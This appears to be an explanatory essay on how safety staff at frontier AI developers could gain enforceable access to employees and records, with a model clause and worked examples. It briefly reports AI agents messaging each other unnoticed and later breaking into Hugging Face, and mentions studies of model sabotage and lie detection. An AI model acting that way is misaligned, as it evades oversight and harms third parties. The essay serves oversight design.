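# How safety staff at frontier AI developers can be guaranteed access to employees and records

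## What the access right is and what it is meant to prevent

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety function consists of the employees whose job is to assess and limit the risks of those models. They depend on information from engineers who report to other managers. An access right is an enforceable entitlement to question employees and read records without an executive's permission. The holder may be the safety function, a board committee or an outside auditor.

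Suppose a safety researcher hears that a model behaved strangely during a training run, the often weeks-long computation in which the model learns. She asks for the run's logs and an hour with the engineer who ran it. The engineer's vice-president says not now, because a release is due and the logs contain trade secrets, and tells her someone will write her a summary next week. All of this may be true, but he wants the release to go out, her questions could delay it, and he alone decides whether his reasons are good enough. His superiors may never learn that she asked. With an access right, the vice-president can still object, but someone with no stake in the release decides whether the objection stands.

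### The people and the documents

The vice-president is one of the company's executives, the senior managers who run it day to day. Executives answer to the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Most directors are part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from papers and presentations that executives prepare. A board can delegate a subject to a committee of its members, such as a safety committee that oversees safety and security. Directors owe the company fiduciary duties, which require them to act with care and put its interests ahead of their own. Acting with care includes finding out the relevant facts before deciding, which gives directors a legal basis for asking to see records. An outside auditor is a firm or non-profit, separate from both the executives and the board, that examines the developer and reports what it finds.

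The strength of a right also depends on which document contains it. A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is its founding document and overrides its bylaws, which override ordinary policies. Executives can usually rewrite those policies on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh. According to a compliance review by Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's charter goes further and requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. Not For Private Gain is an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Such a clause governs how directors weigh the information they have, but does not ensure that they get the information they need.

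### Four ways to filter information

Executives can keep information from someone who holds the access right by delaying, by providing a summary instead of the records, by choosing which records to hand over, or by refusing. Delay is the easiest because the executive never has to say no. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a month's delay takes up over a quarter of the time between releases, and logs that arrive after a release can no longer affect it.

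When an executive sends a summary instead of the records, the right holder sees only an account of them. Even an honest summary can omit the line that mattered, because its writer did not know what the reader was looking for. Sometimes the developer has a decent reason for not sharing the records themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Gomez and colleagues write that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed set of assumptions, and much less on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. That limited the exposure of secrets, but it made METR's conclusion only as reliable as the responses. Gomez and colleagues also recall the 2017 breach at Equifax, where known vulnerabilities went unpatched until attackers used them. The company had documented risk registers and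 incident policies, so someone who read only the policies would have found little wrong.

Selection is harder to notice, because everything the right holder sees is genuine. Executives choose which logs and engineers to make available. Apollo Research is one of four outside organisations that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026. OpenAI picks the staff Apollo's assessors may speak with, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

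When a request is openly refused, the right holder knows what she did not get and can take the matter to someone else. A careful drafter therefore also counts less obvious ways of withholding access as refusals, such as missing the deadline for a reply or sending a summary in place of a log.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often executives filter information, since successful filtering leaves little evidence. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the board lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed", Courthouse News reported. Musk's lawyers used her testimony to support his case, and a lack of confidence is weaker evidence than a proven instance of withholding. But by her account, even directors who could dismiss the chief executive could not be sure they knew enough to make informed decisions.

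Filtering is one cause of ignorance, and failing to understand the evidence is another. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed the company's agents messaging one another but did not grasp what it meant. Two months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An access right lets more people look at such evidence, but it does not ensure that they will understand it.

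### What the access right is not

A body that can stop a release may still be unable to see the information it needs. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, has the authority to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025), but it can act only on concerns that reach it. Conversely, an auditor may be able to read every log and have no say over the release. A veto on releases also comes late, because training and internal use of a model come before its release and carry risks of their own.

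Public transparency differs from an access right because it gives everyone the developer's own account. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the developers it covers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and the state can fine one that breaks its own framework up to a million dollars per violation, according to METR's guide to the rules. Developers must also publish transparency reports, and large ones must send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide. The company's own staff write all of these documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone cannot support well-founded trust, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An access right lets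 a few people see far more than the public does, and they keep most of it confidential. Access and transparency can also help each other. Under SB 53, the time limit for reporting a critical safety incident starts when the developer discovers it, and a company whose safety staff can read the logs is likely to discover more incidents.

A whistleblower volunteers information, whereas the holder of an access right asks for it. The engineer with the odd training run may not report it because they see nothing wrong with it, but would answer a direct question about it truthfully. Being asked also somewhat reduces the risk to the person who answers, provided the rules specify in advance who may ask.

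A dispute at OpenAI suggests why that proviso matters. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had exceeded the mandates of their jobs, and that internal policies were still being developed during the investigation. OpenAI replied, in a statement reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that its inquiry had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but part of the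 dispute is over which conversations the rules allowed, and a written access right would settle that in advance.

### What "non-waivable" covers

A right is non-waivable if its holder cannot give it up by consent and no contract or company policy can limit it. Making an access right non-waivable protects it against two of the four threats it faces, the holder's consent and conflicting contracts. It does not protect against amendment of the document that grants the right or against quiet non-compliance.

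Consent is the easiest to overlook because it looks voluntary. An auditor who wants the work may sign terms that let the developer approve every interview. A head of safety whose pay the chief executive sets may agree to delay her requests until after launch. If the right cannot be waived, neither agreement is binding. The head of safety can still choose to delay a request, but she remains free to make it at any time.

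If the right sits in a policy, an executive can get around this without any waiver by rewriting the policy to remove the right. The defence is to entrench the right, so that repealing it requires the consent of someone outside management. OpenAI's structure includes such a device, though not for access to records. The PBC needs written approval from the nonprofit that controls it before amending its charter to the detriment of the nonprofit's special shares. But such a device can weaken. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the structure in September 2026, every nonprofit director but one also sat on the PBC's board, so the outside consent would have come from largely the same people.

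A conflicting contract can make the access right useless even when the right still formally exists. An engineer's employment agreement may contain a confidentiality clause with no exception for safety staff or auditors, or a customer's contract may forbid the developer to show certain records to anyone. In a 2024 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, members of Congress Warren and Trahan cited revelations that the company had routinely bound employees not to criticise it for the rest of their lives. An engineer who had signed such a clause might well hesitate to answer bluntly, even to someone entitled to ask. Making the right non-waivable helps only where the right takes precedence over the contract. A company can override its own policies and, within limits, the terms it sets for its staff, but it cannot simply cancel what it has promised a customer or an investor.

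A company can stop honoring the access right without changing its wording. Requests go unanswered, or the person who handled them leaves and the company hires no successor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, promises a review at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found the document unchanged after 17 months. A review may still have taken place, and outsiders may be unable to tell. No charter wording prevents this kind of quiet non-compliance. The holder of the right needs deadlines, a log of requests and answers, periodic tests, and a court or regulator to go to when these reveal a failure.

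### Three routes to the same records

Outsiders and directors can get at what engineers know through the board, through an auditor or through a whistleblower channel.

| Route | Who sets it going | What it can reach | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | A director, a board committee, or staff acting for them | In principle any employee or record, including executives' own decisions | Technical matters that part-time directors do not know to ask about |
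| Outside auditor | The auditor, under a contract or a statute | Records and interviews within the agreed scope | Whatever the scope leaves out, and events after the auditor has gone |
| Whistleblower channel | An employee who decides to report | Facts that nobody else knew to ask about | Anything that no employee recognises as wrong or dares to report |

As employees, safety staff see only what their managers let them see. The surest way to give them more access is to have them act for the board. Companies already do this with internal audit, a department that checks the company's own controls and reports to the directors. Gomez and colleagues describe it as having unrestricted access to internal information by design. Their list of what such a department might need ranges from organisation charts to codebases, and includes the staff interviews and logs that the researcher asked the vice-president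 for. They also acknowledge that interviews and document requests take engineers away from other work, some of it safety work, and that wider access to technical material raises the risk of a leak.

The board route fails if nobody has the time to use it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and its safety committee consists of part-time directors.

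Brundage and colleagues want external auditors to see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, and to interview staff where the documents are insufficient. If a company refuses without adequate justification, they argue, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Refusing then has a consequence even where the auditor cannot compel an answer. They think internal audit alone is too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance. Gomez and colleagues concede that outsiders may distrust internal audit because the company is assessing itself, but point out that external teams know less about the developer's systems and that outsourcing the work entirely requires the widest sharing of secrets. Internal and external auditors are poor substitutes for each other, but the two positions are compatible if internal staff with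 board-backed access do the continuous work and outsiders check it.

A whistleblower channel can reveal problems that directors and auditors would not have thought to ask about, but the reports still have to reach someone independent. OpenAI has run an anonymous line since April 2024. It says that its Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that certain issues may also go to the board's Audit Committee. Unless a rule sends serious reports to the directors automatically, company staff decide which ones to pass on and can again filter what the directors see. Employees may also go to the authorities, and Chambers notes that California law forbids frontier developers to prevent them from disclosing certain dangers. However, a reporting channel does not authorize employees to hand over files. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026)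 lists mishandling restricted data as misconduct that staff should report, so an engineer who copies logs for an assessor without authority takes a risk that an access right would remove.

### Whether any developer grants it

The full access right is a design that combines existing rights: directors' powers to inspect records, internal audit's reporting line to the board, auditors' freedom to draw conclusions from being refused access, and whistleblower law. The arrangements OpenAI has publicly described fall short of it. The company's safety committee may have more rights than outsiders know about, because the contract that defines its approval right is unpublished.

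The closest OpenAI has come to such a right is the programme it announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme admits Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for a period. In September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Their access includes model checkpoints, source code, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible, according to the company's announcement as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is much of what the safety researcher wanted, but OpenAI sets the terms and the access lasts for a fixed time, six weeks in the case described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility,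 security or intellectual property, Mother Jones reports. If an employee whom the company has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

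*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, welcomed the pilot as valuable, voluntary work but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair. If the company can refuse an assessor's request for another interview, the assessor still depends on its permission, which an access right is meant to make unnecessary.

This finding applies only to OpenAI and does not show that no developer grants the right. The internal rules of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may give safety staff more or less access than OpenAI's do. Anthropic had pledged embedded evaluators with employee-level access before Altman did, though a pledge is not yet an enforceable right.

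## Drafting the right: who may ask whom for what, and how fast

A developer that decides to grant an access right can borrow much of the wording from existing ones. Legislators, regulators and a professional body have written similar rights for people who examine companies, government agencies and nuclear plants. The drafter will have to choose where those texts differ.

In the UK, sections 499 to 501 of the *Companies Act 2006* let a company's financial auditor read its books and question its staff, and make it a crime to mislead the auditor. In the US, section 406 of Title 5 of the United States Code sets out the powers of inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within. Another US rule, 10 CFR 50.70, gives Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors access to nuclear plants. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) describe the access a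 company's internal audit department should have, but they lack the force of law.

| Model | Whom it binds | What it covers | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies Act, ss. 499–501 | Officers, employees, anyone holding the company's books, UK subsidiaries and their people, and those who held these positions at the relevant time | Books, accounts and vouchers in any form, plus whatever information or explanations the auditor thinks necessary | A fine for failing to answer without delay; the auditor can also seek a court order |
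| United States Code, title 5, s. 406 | The agency, and outsiders through subpoenas | All records and other materials available to the agency that relate to its programs and operations | The inspector general reports an unreasonable refusal to the agency's head; courts enforce subpoenas against outsiders |
| Institute of Internal Auditors, standards 6.1–6.3 | Nobody by law; the board and senior management should enable access | Data, records, information, personnel and physical property necessary for the audit mandate | The head of internal audit documents it and may conclude that the department cannot meet the standards |
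| 10 CFR 50.70 | Applicants for and holders of nuclear licences | Records, premises, activities and licensed materials | The rule itself sets no penalty; the NRC relies on its other powers over licence holders |

According to CustomsMobile, a site that tracks federal regulations, the paragraph on nuclear inspectors' access still had this wording in February 2026. The NRC (2026) proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules that July, so anyone who copies the paragraph should check the latest version.

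### Who may ask and who must answer

The simplest option is to give the right to a single office, such as the head of safety. The company can vet one person thoroughly, and engineers know whose questions they must answer. But nobody can use the right while the post is vacant, and an executive who dislikes the questions may be slow to fill it. The Institute of Internal Auditors advises boards to appoint an interim replacement when the head of internal audit leaves.

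Giving the right to everyone in the safety function removes this weakness and lets the researcher who noticed the odd training run ask about it herself. It also means that more people see secrets and that engineers may have to answer the same question several times. Under the nuclear rule, a plant must admit the inspector assigned to the site and any others whom the NRC's regional administrator has identified as likely to inspect it. A developer could adopt a similar compromise by keeping a list of vetted safety staff, provided that the board controls the list. The list should also include members of the board safety committee, because an employee may find it hard to question the chief executive. If the clause also names outside evaluators, it has to match their contracts.

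The Companies Act has the most careful definition of who must answer. It covers former employees, for information from their time at the company, and anyone who holds the company's books, whatever their job. For a subsidiary outside the UK, the auditor makes the demand of the parent company, which must take all steps reasonably open to it to get the answer.

Unlike a statute, a company's clause binds only the company and those who have accepted the duty in a contract. The drafter therefore has to put a duty to answer into the contracts of employees and contractors, and make it last beyond the job if it is to cover engineers who leave. The parent-company technique works well for a cloud provider that stores the developer's logs. The right holder asks the developer, which must use its own contractual rights to get the data. The inspector-general provision in the United States Code has useful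 wording for this, covering materials "available to" the agency and not only those in its possession.

### Which records the clause covers

A clause can list the types of record it covers or describe a purpose that the records must serve. A list is quick to apply. If "evaluation logs" are on it, nobody can argue about whether an evaluation log is relevant.

A list of specific records goes out of date because developers keep creating new kinds. A list from 2023 would probably not have included messages that AI agents send one another, such as those that a team at OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face break-in. An executive can also put a discussion out of reach without breaking the rule by moving it to an unlisted system. Broad categories stay current for longer, but their boundaries are less clear. Gomez and colleagues, for example, sort a developer's information into structural, procedural,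 operational and technical, and they place logs under both procedural information, which they rate as moderately sensitive, and technical information, which they rate as the most sensitive.

Access limited to a list of questions is narrower still. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved. Such terms leave little room for questions that occur to investigators only after they have seen the first logs.

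A purpose test covers new records, but people can disagree about what serves the purpose, so the clause has to specify who decides. Under section 499 of the Companies Act, the auditor may demand such information "as he thinks necessary", so the auditor decides. The next section, on foreign subsidiaries, covers what he "may reasonably require", which gives a court more room to disagree with him. The nuclear rule allows inspection "as may be necessary" for the purposes of the nuclear statutes, without specifying who decides. For a developer, "reasonably believes may bear on safety" is a workable compromise. The test should not require proof that a record matters, because a right holder cannot prove that before she has read it. The word "reasonably" still lets a reviewer stop an overly broad request, such as one for the whole company's payroll.

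The best approach combines a purpose test, which governs, with a list of examples, which settles the common cases. The inspector-general provision in the United States Code is close to this, because its list of records, reports, audits and papers ends with "other materials" and covers whatever relates to the agency's work. After a dispute over whether "all records" meant every record, Congress made the right override any other law, unless that law expressly refers to the inspector general and limits the access. A company cannot override laws, but it can provide that no internal policy limits the access right unless the policy mentions that right by name and the board has approved the limit.

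Training and evaluation logs should include runs that the team abandoned or repeated. Otherwise, the team could run an evaluation five times and show only the best result. Incident tickets should include their edit history, which shows who lowered the severity rating and when. Monitoring alerts should come with the rules that trigger them, because a team could raise an alert's threshold and then truthfully report that the alert never fired.

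Internal chat mixes work with private life, and some messages are automatically deleted after a set time. Some transcripts of internally deployed agents, the AI systems that a developer's own staff set to work on long tasks, will contain customers' code or personal data. There may also be far too many transcripts for anyone to read, so a right to read them is of little use without a way to search them. The nuclear rule gives inspectors access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, and that standard carries over well here. If an engineer on the team can search the transcripts from her desk, the right holder should be able to do the same.

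Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, are unusual records because someone has to run them; reading one reveals almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model, more queries and more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as the auditor in three tasks. The first was to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer to a query with its answer to a different input, and access to the model's internal layers was decisive. In the second, detecting lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer brought most of the benefit of deeper access, while extra queries and computing power helped modestly. In the third, measuring a model's bias between two groups, queries and computing power mattered more than deeper access.

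The substitution task used small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to a frontier model. Still, it suggests that a clause granting "inspection" of checkpoints should specify the right to query the model, examine its internal workings and use enough computing time to do both.

### Interviews

Safety staff may need to question employees because some facts are never recorded, such as why an engineer stopped a run early. Written questions are easier to schedule and leave a clear record, but a manager or lawyer can edit the answers. A conversation allows follow-up questions. The Companies Act's offence of misleading an auditor applies to both oral and written statements. Inspectors general can take sworn statements, though section 406 does not expressly require employees to give them.

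The clause should also specify who may attend an interview. A sensible rule lets the engineer bring an adviser of his choice and excludes his managers. A manager can supply context and correct a misunderstanding, but an engineer is unlikely to criticise a decision in front of the person who made it. The nuclear rule even requires each plant to give inspectors a rent-free office with "visual and acoustic privacy", and suggests 250 square feet.

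People also need some protection to answer fully. Prosecutors cannot use what someone tells an auditor under section 499 of the Companies Act as evidence against that person, except in a case about misleading the auditor. A company cannot promise anything about criminal trials, but it can promise not to discipline employees on the basis of their own truthful answers. Confessing need not protect a careless engineer from discipline if the company remains free to act on evidence it obtains elsewhere, such as the logs.

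### Deadlines and notice to managers

The working models are vague about time. UK auditors have access to the books "at all times" and must get explanations "without delay", unless that is not reasonably practicable. Inspectors general get "timely" access, and nuclear inspectors get "immediate" access. *Chief Audit Executive Roadblocks* (2026), a factsheet on obstacles that heads of internal audit face, has a sample clause that grants access "at all reasonable times". Under that wording, a developer could argue that the week before a launch is not a reasonable time.

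Vague words can work where a court or regulator enforces them and has long practice in applying them. A developer's internal clause has no such enforcer or practice at first, so a number of days is safer. The deadline should depend on the effort involved, since opening a log in a searchable system takes minutes, while restoring an archived one may take days. A single deadline would be too long for the first or impossible to meet for the second. Section 406 of the United States Code sets fixed periods only for requests for secret grand jury material, giving the Attorney General 15 days to grant or deny them.

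Managers will want notice of requests, and they have some good reasons. An interview takes an engineer away from work, and an unexpected query can slow a training cluster. But notice also gives people time to alter tickets or agree on what to say. To prevent this, the NRC forbids staff at nuclear power plants to announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. The Institute of Internal Auditors leaves the decision to each company, and suggests writing down what auditors should tell managers before, during and after an audit.

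A developer could let the right holder decide whether to give notice and expect her to give it for routine requests. But computer systems record who opened which file, so an executive who can read those records will know about a request even if she gives no notice. The clause should therefore restrict who can see the records.

### Copies, confidentiality and preservation

None of the four texts explicitly grants a right to take copies, although an inspector general's subpoena obliges outsiders to produce documents. A developer's clause should grant that right explicitly, because without a copy the right holder cannot compare a ticket with a later version or show the board what she saw.

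The argument against copying is that every copy can be stolen. This argument is strongest for model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Gomez and colleagues recommend measures between full access and none, including "clean rooms", where auditors can examine material but not take it away, and access that is limited in time or in the number of queries. They cite Apollo Research's work with OpenAI on o3 and o4-mini, in which Apollo read the models' internal reasoning under both kinds of limit. Such limits suit weights and raw reasoning traces, but they would mostly slow people down if applied to incident tickets. For ordinary records, it is enough to keep copies inside the company's systems, in a folder that the managers under examination cannot open.

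A developer can protect secret records by requiring the people who read them to keep them confidential, rather than by withholding them, as companies often do. In answering comments on its inspectors' access, the NRC rejected a restriction because the law already obliges federal employees to keep proprietary information confidential. It added that it reviews inspection reports for such information before publishing them. Section 406 likewise does not authorise inspectors general to publish what other laws keep secret. The Institute of Internal Auditors forbids auditors to use what they learn for personal gain, or to disclose it to unauthorised people unless they have a legal or professional responsibility to disclose it. A developer's clause needs the same exception, because a confidentiality duty meant to protect trade secrets could otherwise stop a right holder from warning a regulator.

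None of the provisions compared here directly requires anyone to preserve records. The closest is section 498 of the Companies Act, which requires the auditor to investigate whether the company has kept adequate accounting records and to report if it has not. Accountants have well-established ideas of what adequate records are, but developers do not yet have them for agent transcripts or abandoned evaluations.

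One option is to forbid anyone to alter or delete the relevant records once a request arrives. This costs little, but it doesn't help if the chat system has already erased the messages. A minimum retention period solves that problem but costs more, especially for checkpoints, which are large. It also leaves more personal data and secrets for an intruder to find. A drafter can combine the two rules and set a long retention period for small records such as tickets and alerts, while requiring the company to keep only the checkpoints it has evaluated or used. The company can log when any other checkpoint is deleted, since an entry takes almost no space.

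### What follows a refusal

Under the Companies Act, failing to answer an auditor without delay can bring only a fine, while knowingly or recklessly making a materially misleading statement can bring up to two years in prison. The difference makes sense because an auditor can see when an answer is missing but may never discover that one is false. The word "recklessly" is worth copying because it would cover a manager who assures the safety team that all the logs are there without having looked.

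UK auditors must also state in their report if they cannot get all the information they need. The United States Code gives inspectors general a weaker arrangement in one respect, because they report an unreasonable refusal to the head of the agency, who may have ordered it. They also cannot subpoena federal agencies. If the Attorney General denies them grand jury material, however, committees of Congress must receive the reasons within 30 days. A company can imitate this by reporting every refusal to directors, who rank above the executives who refused.

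Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, if the board or senior management will not provide the required conditions, the head of internal audit should write down their reasons and make them available to the outside assessor who reviews the department. This mainly embarrasses companies that care about their rating.

A developer can treat misleading a right holder as serious misconduct, though it cannot make it a crime. It can also require its board to assume that a withheld record is unfavourable, an adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues propose for outside auditors. The strongest option is to stop the training run or release in question until the record arrives. This gives executives a strong reason to produce it quickly, but it also gives each right holder a temporary veto. A company that fears this will probably grant the right to fewer people or define the records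 more narrowly. An adverse inference is the better starting point, since the directors can still decide to stop the work.

### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any company's documents. Its time limits are examples, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to local employment and privacy law.

> **Access to people and records (illustration)**
>
> 1. *Holders.* The head of safety, each member of the board safety committee and each employee on the committee's access list (a "right holder") may use this clause without anyone's permission.
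> 2. *Persons bound.* This clause binds the company, its subsidiaries and their directors, officers and employees. The company must include the same duties in its contracts with contractors and employees, and employees' duties must continue after the job ends.
> 3. *Records.* A right holder may read any record that the company or a person bound holds or can obtain, if she reasonably believes that it may bear on the safety or security of a model. Examples are training and evaluation logs, checkpoints, incident tickets, work messages, monitoring alerts and agent transcripts. A screener appointed by the committee must first remove purely personal content from messages.
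> 4. *Interviews.* A right holder may question any person bound, without that person's managers present. The person must answer truthfully and completely. The company may not discipline anyone for a truthful answer.
> 5. *Deadlines.* The company must open records in its live systems within one working day, deliver other records within five, and make a person available within two.
> 6. *Notice.* Nobody may tell a manager about a request without the right holder's consent, except that anyone may consult the general counsel, who must keep it confidential.
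> 7. *Copies and confidentiality.* A right holder may copy any record except model weights. She may query and examine models inside the company's secure systems, with the computing time she reasonably needs. She may use what she learns only to assess or reduce risk, and may share it only with other right holders, the board and anyone legally entitled to receive it.
> 8. *Preservation.* Once a request arrives, nobody may alter or delete the records it covers. Even without a request, the company must keep the types of record listed in paragraph 3 for 12 months, except checkpoints that it has neither evaluated nor used.
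> 9. *Refusal.* Only the general counsel may object, in writing and before the deadline. The only grounds are that the law forbids disclosure, that legal privilege applies, that disclosure would create an immediate security danger, or that the request falls outside paragraph 3. An independent reviewer must decide within five working days. A late or partial answer, or a summary, counts as a refusal. The company must report every refusal to the committee the same day. Unless the reviewer upholds the objection, the committee must assume that the record is unfavourable. Knowingly or recklessly misleading a right holder is serious misconduct.

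### Three requests under the clause

The first example is the researcher who wanted the logs of the strange training run and an hour with the engineer. She is on the access list, and she now also asks to send two thousand queries to a checkpoint from that run that the team has already evaluated. The vice-president again offers a summary next week, because a release is due and the logs contain trade secrets.

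The vice-president is not the person who may object, and neither of his reasons is a valid ground for objection. The company must open the logs by the end of the next working day and make the engineer available within two working days. The researcher runs her queries inside the secure system and never holds the weights. Giving her only the summary counts as a refusal, and the board safety committee must be told the same day. The vice-president can still dispute how much computing time she "reasonably needs". He would probably lose that argument if she wanted to run two thousand queries, though he might have a point if she wanted to run two million.

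Her next request is harder. The engineer tells her that the release date was decided before the evaluations began, so she asks for the emails in which it was decided and for the finance team's revenue forecast for the launch. The general counsel objects that a revenue forecast has no bearing on a model's safety.

She should get the emails, because they may show that no test result could have delayed the release. The case for giving her the forecast is less clear. She would learn little about the model from the sums of money, but the launch date the finance team assumed, and the day it made that assumption, could confirm what the engineer said. A reviewer might release the dates and withhold the sums. If the forecast is in a live system, the whole dispute can take six working days: one until the deadline, when the general counsel may still object, and five for the reviewer. If someone has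 to retrieve the forecast from an archive, the dispute can take ten. A purpose test always causes some delay of this kind. After one such dispute, the committee could add records of release decisions to the examples in the clause, which would make the next request quicker.

Finally, the engineer mentions that he and a colleague discussed the run in private messages, some on the company's chat system and some on their own phones. The researcher asks for all the engineer's private messages from that month.

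That request is too broad, since the researcher has no reason to believe that most of the messages bear on a model's safety. She narrows it to messages between the two engineers about the run. Messages on the company's system are records the company holds, even though the software labels them private. The screener removes anything purely personal, such as a remark about a colleague's divorce, and the researcher reads the rest.

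The clause also covers the messages on the phones, because it applies to records held by anyone it binds. The Companies Act similarly lets auditors question anyone who holds the company's books, so an accountant who keeps the ledger at home must still answer them. The engineer must produce the messages about the run, but the clause gives nobody the power to search his phone. If he refuses, the company can do no more than discipline him. In some countries privacy law may excuse him from producing the messages, and the general counsel would then have a valid objection.

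The researcher can still ask him in an interview what he wrote, and he must answer truthfully. He may not delete the messages once she has asked for them, although the company has no technical means of stopping him. If they disappear anyway, his colleague may still have a copy, which she must also hand over.

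## Placing safety staff outside the control of those they examine

The model clause lets the researcher read the logs and question the engineer even if the vice-president objects. But if he is also the researcher's boss, he can rate her work poorly at the end of the year, keep her off the next project she wants, or move two of her colleagues to another team. None of this breaks the clause, and he can give an ordinary business reason for each decision.

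An executive who has control over a safety researcher often won't have to do anything to limit her questions, because she will ask fewer if she expects to be punished for them. The clause requires the company to report every refusal to the board safety committee, but if she never makes a request, there is no refusal to report. The directors may then be unable to tell whether executives respect the right or staff are afraid to use it.

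How much safety staff have to fear from the people they examine depends largely on whom the head of safety reports to, who appoints and removes her, who sets her budget, and whether she routinely meets directors in private. The reporting line comes first because it determines the other three unless the company arranges them separately.

### The reporting line

Managers usually propose their employees' pay, review their work and approve their spending. If the head of safety reports to the head of research, these powers belong to the person responsible for the training runs that the safety team examines.

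It is better for the head of safety to report to the chief executive than to the head of research. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, gives the two heads equal rank, and lets the chief executive settle disputes between them quickly. But the chief executive is also responsible for release dates and revenue, so a conflict of interest remains.

Management loses its power over the mandate, pay and employment of the head of the safety team only if she reports to the directors. Part-time directors can't supervise daily work, however, and someone has to approve her leave and invoices. One solution is for a board committee to decide these matters while an executive handles administration. The company should list what counts as administration, because an executive who approves each new hire as an administrative matter controls the size of the team.

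### Appointment, pay and removal

The committee should choose the head of safety, set her pay and be the only body that can dismiss her. Executives can still propose candidates, since they know the field better than most directors do. Her bonus should not depend on release dates or revenue.

Dismissal is hard to define, because an executive who cannot sack the head of safety may still be able to reorganise her department, transfer her best people or create a new post above hers. The rule therefore has to cover demotion, reassignment and changes to her duties, and an executive who wants any of these should have to give the committee his reasons in writing. A fixed term also helps, because the committee then has to justify ending it early. But if the term expires just before a major release, she has a reason to keep quiet in the hope of being renewed.

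The head of safety's staff need some of the same protection she does, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests, whatever the reasons for it. Because a committee cannot review every researcher's pay rise, it can leave those decisions to her and require that either she or the committee consent before anyone else dismisses a member of her team.

### Budget and meetings

Executives can also weaken the access right by understaffing the safety team, since three people can read only a small share of agent transcripts. The committee should therefore approve the safety budget, and it should see what the head of safety requested before executives made any cuts. The budget should have a separate line for computing time, because research teams will want the same chips in the week before a launch. Executives may fairly object that directors cannot weigh safety spending against everything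 else the company needs. The committee could meet that objection by setting only a minimum budget and leaving any increase to management.

Private meetings with directors work best on a fixed schedule. If the head of safety has to request one, executives will infer that something is wrong and want to know what. The committee can avoid this by seeing her without executives at every regular meeting, so that her presence doesn't suggest a problem.

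Letting safety staff write to directors is a poor substitute for placing them outside the control of those they examine. Ed Pierson, a retired senior manager from Boeing's 737 MAX factory, wrote to every member of the company's board in February 2019, after the first of two fatal crashes of that aircraft. According to the House Transportation Committee's report on the aircraft, he warned of exhausted staff, schedule pressure and quality problems, and no director replied. The directors had no duty to answer him. The second crash came less than three weeks after he wrote. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash, so a reply might not have prevented the second one.

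### Three arrangements compared

The table compares three ways of organising the work. The entries describe typical designs, and a company can vary them.

| | Safety team under the head of research | Internal audit under a board committee | Safety team with a dual reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the leader's pay and can dismiss her | The head of research | The committee | The committee, after hearing the executive |
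| Who sets the budget | The head of research | The committee | The committee sets a minimum, which the executive may raise |
| Private meetings with directors | On request, if at all | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| Contact with daily work | Constant | Occasional, during audits | Frequent |
| Main weakness | It depends on the people it examines | It may arrive after the decision | The executive and the committee may give conflicting instructions |

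A safety team inside the research department hears about a risky experiment while the engineers are still planning it, and can help to change it. This placement suits people whose main job is to build safeguards, but suits examiners much less well, for the reasons given above.

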